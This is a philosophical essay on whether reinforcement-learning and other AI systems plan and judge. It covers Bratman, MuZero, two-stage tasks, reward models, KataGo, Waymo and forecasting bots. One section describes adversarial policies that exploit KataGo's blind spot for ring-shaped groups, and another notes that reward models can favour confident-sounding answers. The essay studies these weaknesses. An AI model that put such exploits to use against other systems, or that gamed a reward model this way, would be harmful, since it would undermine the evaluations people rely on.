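Engineers have built machines based on Bratman's account. In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, a program stores beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of known ways to achieve things. One process proposes ways to fill in the current plans, and another looks for new opportunities. A filter then discards any option that conflicts with an existing plan, and the program weighs only the remaining options. An override lets certain conflicting options through anyway, as it might the Washington concert in Cariani's example, though the program may still decide to keep its original plan.

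The filter must use much less computation than full deliberation to be useful, so it will sometimes discard an option that full deliberation would have selected. The 1988 paper left open what should trigger the override. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that takes almost no computation to check.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, show how such a machine could reach its commitments by calculation. In their example, a politician can keep a safe seat in the US House of Representatives, worth 200, or run for the Senate, where winning is worth 300 and losing 100. The Senate is the better choice if the chance of winning is above one half, and an opinion poll could help estimate that chance. The agent works through the tree of choices and chance events, finds the branch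 with the best expected payoff, and adopts it as an intention. The comparison resembles MuZero's, but this agent then keeps the result. Simulation and commitment can therefore be successive stages of one process, so both accounts can describe how the same agent works.

Reinforcement learning has a simpler form of commitment, called an option. An option groups many small actions under one choice, such as "walk to the square below the box", and has its own policy and a rule for when to stop. An agent that simulates whole options can look much further ahead in the same number of planning steps. If it lets each option run to its end, it also stops comparing alternatives in the meantime, which gives its behavior some of the stability of a plan. But an option doesn't rule out later choices that conflict with it, and it already contains a policy for every step, whereas a person's plan leaves problems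 to solve later.

Some language-model agents come closer to Bratman's picture. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies his account to current AI agents and stresses that an agent with an intention considers new options in light of that intention. If an agent writes a to-do list, consults it before each step and works out the details as it goes, the list is partial and lasting and could play this role. A researcher could test whether it does by changing an item on the list and seeing whether the agent changes course.

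### What a pattern of choices can show

Researchers who study people can't read a search tree or edit a plan, so they look for planning in patterns of choice. The most popular test is the two-stage task. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people about 200 trials each. On each trial, the person chose between two symbols. The first led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and the second did the reverse. On that screen, the person chose between two more options and sometimes won money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so there was always more to learn.

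The revealing trials are those on which a symbol leads to its less usual screen. Suppose both screens seem to be worth 0.5. A player picks the first symbol, lands on the second screen and wins, which raises that screen's estimated value to 0.6. A simple model-free learner gives the credit to the symbol it chose, raises that symbol's value too, and picks it again. A model-based learner calculates

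first symbol: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

second symbol: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switches, because the second symbol is the better way to reach the screen where it won. The table shows which way each result pushes the next choice.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
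| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% for the model-based method and 61% for the model-free one. If this test measures planning, people only partly planned, even on a task designed to detect planning.

However, a learner can produce the model-based pattern without simulating anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan (*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, 2015) built an artificial agent that learned fixed responses to the last trial, such as "after a win on the second screen, choose the second symbol". Its choices looked model-based even under an improved analysis, although it never predicted where a symbol would lead. A heavily trained animal could learn the same habit. Akam and colleagues also found that planning brought no advantage in the original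 task. Their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, while random choice would have won on 50%.

Another imitator, the successor representation, stores a table M of how often the agent can expect to visit each later state s′ from its current state s, with visits further in the future counting for less. It calculates values as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′. Suppose an agent has learned that the left door of a house leads to the kitchen and the right door to the library. M is 0.9 for each of these pairs, and the kitchen is worth 10 and the library 5, so the doors are worth 9 and 4.5. One day the agent enters the kitchen from the garden and finds no food there. The formula now gives 0 for the left door and 4.5 for the right one, so the agent changes doors immediately, without imagining either route.

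This agent would pass the test with spoiled food pellets from the first section. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that much of the evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people comes from tests like this, which change the rewards but not the routes. Changing the routes would distinguish this agent from one that simulates one step at a time. Suppose the food stays in the kitchen, but builders swap the two corridors, and each agent discovers this when someone puts it down halfway along one of them. The agent that simulates each step can work out that the kitchen is now behind the right door. The other agent's stored table will still connect the kitchen with the left door until that agent has started from the doors again.

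Better experiments therefore change the routes as well as the rewards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a study that changed each separately. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, researchers sometimes reversed which first choice usually led to which second state, so that fixed responses of the kind Akam and colleagues described would stop working. Planning could also be mistaken for model-free learning. A person might use a model to choose a whole sequence, such as "first symbol, then left", and repeat it after a win wherever the symbol led. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers this possibility.

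These results weaken one step in *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, which treats sensitivity to transitions and rewards as evidence that people plan by simulation. That sensitivity is some evidence, but habits and stored tables can produce much of it. The results also mean that, when testing MuZero, it isn't enough to change the rewards and see whether its search chooses differently. Researchers should also change what the actions lead to, for example by adding a wall to a Sokoban level, and see whether the system finds a new route on its first attempt. With machines, they can also look inside the network.

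### Objections to calling it planning

Some people object that these systems can't really plan because someone else supplied their goals. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk from May 2026, Sripada explains that an agent given a reward function that ranks cheese above grapes may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. Learning cannot change the ranking, because the ranking determines what counts as an improvement. Adding a second reward function to select the first doesn't solve the problem, because the same limits apply to the second.

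But Sripada uses this argument to deny that such agents are morally responsible, and says that complex ones can deliberate and plan. That seems right, since a courier who takes a parcel to an address chosen by the sender still plans the route. People may also acquire their particular goals from a fixed starting point supplied by biology. In Sripada's example, a child comes to care about a football team by spending time with a father and friends. People and machines may still differ. According to a programme published by UMass Amherst, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* that biological reward signals are only evidence of what is valuable to us. Evidence can mislead, so a person might discover that something rewarding was not worth having. That would matter for whether they chose a good goal, but they could plan how to reach a bad one equally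 well.

A second objection is that a system like MuZero only transforms arrays of numbers that represent nothing, so it can't be comparing futures. Enactivist philosophers doubt that even human action depends on internal representations. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply that the states used in reinforcement learning represent the expected results of actions. These representations succeed if they lead to reward, not if they describe the surroundings accurately. Rusanen and colleagues add that the results belong to the algorithm's own simplified environment, which may or may not correspond to real things such as hands and leaves.

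The prediction that a cube would attach itself to RP1's robot arm can be called false only because it was about the cube, which helps to answer the objection. For planning, it is enough that an internal state represents the result of an action, can misrepresent it, and affects the choice. Brian Cantwell Smith also requires a commitment to the world itself, but as a condition of judgement.

A calculation can be planning, depending on what it is about and what the system does with the result, so those who say that all this is only calculation have not shown that it isn't planning. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will hold before sending a lorry across is planning the crossing. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, reply differently, drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. They distinguish abilities, which an agent develops through practice and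 feedback, from mere dispositions such as the fragility of a vase. In their view, reinforcement-learning systems can have abilities, while systems built from fixed logical rules have only dispositions. This difference is real, but it concerns how the systems acquired their competence, not whether they compare options by their predicted results. A chess program with hand-written rules also makes that comparison, which is absent from a reflex even when practice has perfected it.

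The most radical objection is that there is no fact about the system to discover. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. To dismiss this goal as trivial, we need a principle for telling trivial goals from meaningful ones, and we can't get that principle from the thermostat itself. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. In a March 2026 talk, Abel said that the field still lacks a precise definition of agency (described in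 Sensorimotor AI, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, 2026).

The argument is strongest when an observer has only behaviour to go on, because many different goals would explain the same actions. It is weaker for MuZero, because the reward and the search procedure are written in the program, and researchers can interfere with the search and observe the effects. The answer still depends on where we draw the system's boundary. MuZero's policy network proposes moves without planning, but the program as a whole compares moves before it acts. These descriptions don't conflict, because they are about different systems. Once we have said which system we mean, it is not up to us whether its predictions affect its choices.

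### Verdicts on four kinds of system

The answer depends on the kind of system and on the account of planning. In the table, "plans as commitments" refers to Bratman's account.

| System | Planning as simulation | Working test | Plans as commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (MuZero) | Yes | Yes, where the search affects the move | No |
| Sequence optimisation (model-predictive control, RP1) | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
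| Policy trained in simulation (Dreamer) | Only during training | No, as far as its design shows | No |
| Network with learned internal plans (DRC) | Probably, in a simple form | Yes, in a simple form | Partly |

Tree search plans in an ordinary but limited sense, because its predictions can reverse the policy network's first preference. Tests that removed the search showed that it matters far more in some tasks than in others. When the search could not have changed which move MuZero chose, it would be more accurate to say that MuZero acted from habit, even though its planner was running.

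Sequence optimisation is perhaps the clearest case of planning in the ordinary sense. The controller has a list of future actions, which it revises based on the predicted result. It usually discards the list after an action or two, so it has little of the commitment that a traveller makes by booking a hotel, but it still uses the list to choose what to do.

Judging by its design, Dreamer's trained policy does not plan, because it simulates only during training. It acts like a chess player who sees a strong move at a glance. Experiments could still overturn this conclusion by showing that the policy network looks ahead internally.

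A system that doesn't plan might still act intentionally. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) examines a legal definition on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning, and the paper suggests that even a model-free agent might meet it, though this may stretch the word "belief" too far, as the paper notes. Evidence that a system intended a result therefore doesn't establish that it planned it, or vice versa.

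DRC is the most surprising case, because its designers gave it no model and no search. The interventions and the competition between its paths showed that it still compares alternatives crudely and acts on the result. It also has more of the features Bratman describes than MuZero does. Of the four systems, only DRC routinely carries an unfinished plan from one step to the next and fills it in while acting. It doesn't, however, settle a question and then refuse to reopen it, as a person with a train ticket might.

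## Whether evaluating options amounts to judging

A system that compares routes needs some way to rate where they lead. MuZero uses a value function, while in DRC the stronger path suppresses the weaker one. Rating options does not by itself meet the working test for judging from the first section, although people readily describe both systems as judging one option better than another. Under that test, a system judges if it assesses a case that no ready rule settles, responds to the considerations relevant to that case, and can detect when its own assessment is unreliable.

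### What does the evaluating

Value functions are easiest to follow in Go, where the value is the chance of winning. KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, its creator, David Wu, explains that a neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and that a search then improves the suggestions and the estimates, much as in MuZero.

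Suppose KataGo's search gives move A a 62% chance of winning and move B 58%, so KataGo plays A. A Go teacher who preferred A could explain that it protects a weak group in the corner, but the percentages don't include reasons. Choosing by these percentages also presupposes that winning is the goal. If the opponent is a nervous beginner who needs an instructive game, B may be the better move, which an estimate of the chance of winning can't show.

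The percentages do reflect a kind of uncertainty. Go involves no luck, so with perfect play every position is already won, lost or drawn. Wu points out that an estimate of 70% therefore means the system is uncertain about the result. But that estimate could be based on thousands of similar positions, 70% of which led to a win, or on a guess about a kind of position that rarely came up in training.

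Many tasks have no final score to predict. To train a language model to give helpful answers, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.6, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 80% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing, and the scores don't show whether both answers are bad. The model also learns which answers people preferred, and those may not be the correct ones. If people couldn't follow two proofs and chose the one that sounded more confident, the model learns to give higher scores to proofs that sound confident.

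Developers also use language models as graders. The model receives a question, an answer and a list of criteria, and writes a mark, often with an explanation. The explanation may have had no influence on the mark, even though it seems to supply the reasons that a bare number lacks. A researcher could test this by correcting the fault that the explanation mentions and seeing whether the mark goes up.

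### Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith held that no evaluator of these kinds could judge. His 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, develops a distinction between reckoning and judgement, which he also sets out in the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*. There he describes reckoning as the calculation at which computers excel, and judgement as deliberative thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith also calls judgement dispassionate, and Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, explains that by this he meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

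Suppose a nurse has to give a drug at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The chart lists the patient's weight as 7 kilograms, so the dose comes to 14 milligrams. But the patient is a grown man, and somebody has left a zero off the chart. Checking the arithmetic again would not help, because the arithmetic is correct. A nurse who is concerned with the man and not just the chart will notice the error and stop.

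Smith generalises from cases like this. To judge, a system must distinguish the world from its own representation of the world, and correct the representation when the two conflict. It must also care about the difference, because otherwise it has no stake in getting things right. Smith thought present systems fail here. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he writes that they represent the world "in ways that matter to us, not to them".

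Smith's argument requires a system to defer to the world and to care about something, but a system could do the first without the second. A hospital could install a program that compares the weight on a patient's chart with a reading from the bed's scales and raises an alarm if they differ. The program would defer to the world in that one respect, though nothing would matter to it. Smith could reply that the hospital's staff did the caring when they decided what to check, and that the program would miss every error they had not foreseen. The first part of this reply is a claim about minds, which no test of performance can settle. The second part implies that systems that don't care will fail in situations nobody prepared them for, which experiments can test.

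Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's conception is highly idealised and that people often fall short of it, as Smith admits. To decide whether to give a task to a person or a machine, we would therefore need to know how often people exercise judgement, not just that they are capable of it, and whether their failures do more harm than the machine's. Pamuk adds that the standard has changed in the past. People once took great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but came to regard calculation as mindless once machines could do it.

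Some moral theories don't need Smith's distinction between judgement and reckoning. A utilitarian, who holds that the right action is the one with the best overall results, could regard a moral decision as an enormous calculation. Pamuk also notes that Smith gives no way to tell which tasks need judgement, and suggests that political decisions do while purely technical ones do not.

Pamuk's reply is strong on the practical question. If a smoke alarm detects fires more reliably than a night watchman, a warehouse owner should install one. But nobody would conclude that the alarm judges, and Pamuk does not claim that machines meet Smith's standard. The suggested boundary also leaves out familiar uses of the word "judgment". Go is not political, yet Wu says that playing it depends on "very fuzzy judgment calls", because no player can work out every consequence of a move.

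Wu's remark suggests a less demanding notion of judgement, close to the working test, as sound assessment in cases the rules don't cover. The system must also recognise when its assessment might be wrong, which keeps the part of Smith's demand that experiments can examine. It doesn't need ethical commitment or concern for how things turn out.

### Sutton on evaluating what is new

Richard Sutton, the designer of Dyna, argued in a 2026 talk that ordinary generative AI cannot make real discoveries. He said discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones, as happens in evolution, science and reinforcement learning. In his view, a model that has only learned to imitate text can produce variations but cannot tell which are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises the argument.

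One reply is that developers no longer stop at imitation. When they train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, an automatic check supplies the evaluation that imitation lacks, and training preserves what succeeded. Sutton largely agrees. Sutton's criticism is aimed at models that don't evaluate their output while they run, and Sutton lists AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes programs, among the systems capable of true discovery.

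Evaluation helps only if the system produces something worth keeping. If a model writes a correct proof in 1% of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include one 47% of the time, and training can reinforce it. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance falls to about one in 16,000. Checking each step separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. The model will write the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. If a program checks each step and the model retries until it is right, the model needs only about 40 attempts at single steps.

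A proof checker applies fixed rules, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so these checks don't count as judgement by the working test. Sutton's argument is therefore about evaluation in a broad sense, which includes cases that a ready rule settles. Judgement is needed earlier, when someone has to decide which line is worth pursuing before any check is possible. Sutton's example of AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished professional players in 2016, is a better candidate for judgement. The rules of Go determine the winner only at the end of the game, so the program had to choose the move by estimating where it would lead.

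### Knowing when an estimate is unreliable

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. One common scoring method takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score on average

0.7 × ln 0.70 + 0.3 × ln 0.30 = −0.61

and one who says 99% will score

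0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01 = −1.39.

The scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving their honest probability and severely penalises them for being sure and wrong. KataGo is trained with a similar penalty on its estimates of who will win, which encourages good calibration on the games it trains on.

But calibration is an average, so it can hide a weakness. Suppose a program estimates a 99% chance of winning each of 10,000 ordinary games and wins 9,900 of them. It then makes the same estimate for each of 100 games of an unusual kind and wins three. It has won 98% of all 10,100 games, so its estimates look almost right overall, even though they were far too high for the unusual games.

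Engineers often find such cases by training several networks and comparing their estimates. For one position, five networks might give winning chances of 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%. For another, they might give 35%, 55%, 75%, 90% and 95%. The average is 70% both times, but the wide spread in the second set suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. The same method works for world models. If several models predict different results for an action, plans that depend on that action may be unreliable too. MuZero predicts unfamiliar sequences of actions poorly, and because it has only one model, it can't use this method to detect the problem.

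The method fails if all the networks share the same weakness, and strong Go programs turned out to have one in common.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In 2026, KataGo played an official match against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional Go player. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap and extra time because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

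In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in over 97% of games but lost to human amateurs. The opponent trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore find KataGo's particular weaknesses without learning to play Go well.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The trained opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The opponent's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually, so near-certainty was not the only possible evaluation of the position.

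Wu suspects that the network has learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. For example, players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who controls the four points diagonally next to it, but in a ring, eyes that look false can keep the group alive. In *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Wu argues that the ring must cause the failure, because KataGo can solve similar problems that have no large ring.

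One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Others have used the trick against several other strong programs. Comparing those programs' estimates might therefore have revealed little, since all the estimates could have been confident but wrong.

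More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. The larger search looks further ahead but relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to beat the program and training the program to beat that opponent. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes the board mostly in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

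The first two defences worked well against opponents used in training, but none of the three withstood newly trained opponents. The table includes two results against the program trained over nine rounds. The researchers trained the "final opponent" to attack it at the end of those rounds, and they trained the "separate opponent" independently.

| Go program | Opponent | Simulations per move by the Go program | Opponent's win rate |
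|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with training on rings | Newly trained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separate opponent | 512 | 81% |

*Iterated adversarial training*, a web page that presents the games, reports that the separate opponent's win rate dropped from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. More search can therefore correct some of these mistakes. But the final opponent still won 42% of games when the program it attacked searched much more, and training that opponent took only about a quarter as much computation as training the program.

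The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never have to evaluate rings correctly. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between the two designs, which reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. They tested this on 24 existing games, so the result does not show how the network would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

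In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of such positions correctly, because its training includes many more examples of them. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover them all, whereas a person can usually grasp the idea after seeing a few.

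A person who had lost three large groups in the same way would start to worry about the fourth, but KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so its evaluations are just as confident in the thousandth game as in the first. The defeats alone may be an unfair basis for comparison with people, who also misread rings at first. No human professional has ever faced an opponent that practised for years against a frozen copy of them, and such an opponent might well find human blind spots too.

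The working test has three requirements, and KataGo does well on two of them in ordinary play. It assesses positions that no ready rule settles, and its assessments respond to what matters on the board, since otherwise it could not beat professionals. It fails the third requirement where that requirement matters most, because it gives no reliable sign that a ring of stones is outside its competence. This failure gives some support to Smith's prediction about situations that nobody prepared a system for. It doesn't show that caring is what KataGo is missing, since a better detector of unfamiliar positions might help just as much.

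### Driverless cars at a road closure

In September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compared its cars' record with that of human drivers over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries. An 82% reduction would imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists, but warns that the result depends on the method of comparison.

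TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that also found a large advantage. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

We can learn little from average crash rates about how Waymo's cars handle rare situations. Suppose a driverless car comes to a freeway closed for construction, with a highway patrol car standing in the lane ahead. Steering round the patrol car is sensible if it has broken down, but wrong if its driver is keeping traffic away from a danger. To tell the difference, a driver has to work out why the car is there. This is closer to what the working test describes than most of the driving behind the crash figures is. In that driving, much of the cars' safety advantage could come from never being drunk, tired or distracted. But people misread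 closures too, and the crash figures don't show whether Waymo's cars would do so more or less often.

Waymo's cars predict how other road users will move and choose a path accordingly, which is planning by the working test. But their crash rate measures the whole service, including sensors, maps and the choice of where to operate, so we can't tell from it how much planning or reinforcement learning contributed. The crash rate is good evidence that the cars are safe on average, but only weak evidence that they judge unusual situations well.

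### Forecasting bots and professional forecasters

Forecasting tests judgement more directly. Forecasters have no ready rule for working out how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter or whether a company will go public by March, and they have to say how sure they are. Their results are meaningful only by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record would be unimpressive if every question were as easy as whether the sun will rise.

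The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares bots with professional forecasters. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

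Most of these bots are language models scripted to search for news, produce several forecasts and combine them. Training the underlying models usually involves some reinforcement learning, but the bots don't have to simulate courses of action and choose among them. The contest therefore tests assessment largely apart from planning. It also tests whether the bots' confidence matches their accuracy, at least on average, because a team whose forecasts were often confident and wrong would have lost far more points.

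The result does not mean any bot forecasts as well as a professional. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar results on another set of questions, some of which come with the current price from a prediction market. That price is already a forecast, since it reflects what many traders expect. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than the price they received, and that none clearly beat it. The human experts' combined forecast came close but didn't clearly beat it either. A program that just repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of the forecasters without assessing anything.

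Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, makes a related objection in *Not So Fast*. It argues that a bot relying on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas the company's human forecasters barely changed theirs on one occasion when news had moved the market, and were right. One example from an interested party is not much evidence, but it does suggest that a better test would include questions where the market or the latest headline is misleading. A forecaster that keeps its view on such questions, for good reasons, is judging in a way that one copying the market or the news can't.

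Among the systems considered here, the best forecasting bots have the strongest claim to judge in the thinner sense. They assess particular cases that no rule settles, and their confidence is reasonably well calibrated on average. KataGo has a weaker claim because its confidence is so badly misplaced on rings. A reward model that produces only a score has a weaker claim still, since the score doesn't indicate how reliable it is. None of these results shows that a system meets Smith's standard, which also requires that the outcome matter to the system.

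### Judging well and being answerable

Making a judgement is different from being responsible for it, although people who make judgements usually have to answer for them. Sripada writes about responsibility, asking when it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish an agent. The argument that reinforcement-learning agents are never truly responsible rests on their inability to correct a bad reward function through learning.

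Sripada considers several attempts to escape this conclusion. Adding randomness to an agent's choices makes it less predictable but no more responsible. A designer could instead give the agent the goal of doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is. But another designer could give an agent the goal of doing whatever its selfish interests require. That agent might discover through careful reasoning that deception is wrong, but the discovery would not affect what it does.

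A more promising attempt compares rewards with starting beliefs. Two people who begin with different beliefs about a coin will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, so perhaps agents with different rewards would also converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that the comparison matches the wrong parts. An agent's value estimates are like beliefs, because both change with learning. The reward function is like the standard that makes one belief more accurate than another, and watching the coin doesn't change that standard.

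A learned reward model also has a training objective, such as matching the preferences of the people who compared answers. Training changes the model, but the model can't revise that objective by learning to meet it.

Even if all of this is right, it has no bearing on how well a system assesses a case. A forecasting bot could give excellent probabilities even though it never chose its goal and it would make no sense to blame it for a bad forecast. A person can also be answerable without having judged well, or at all. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's tribute describes colleagues who rely on AI tools and don't check the case references, some of which are invented. Those lawyers are answerable for their filings because they failed to exercise judgement.

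Smith's definition makes responsible action part of judgement. If "responsible" is meant in Sripada's sense, the definition could imply that no person has ever judged anything. Sripada thinks it is an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement-learning agents, and if they are, the argument that such agents don't judge applies to people too. Smith's defenders could avoid this by reading "responsible" as careful and conscientious, which doesn't require that anyone deserve blame.

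Smith also drew a practical conclusion that holds on either reading. As Pamuk reports it, until machines have genuine intelligence, people should use them only where they are prepared to take responsibility for the data and every step of the reasoning. Few people could take that much responsibility for a network with billions of weights, but anyone who uses one can still take responsibility for the decision to use it.
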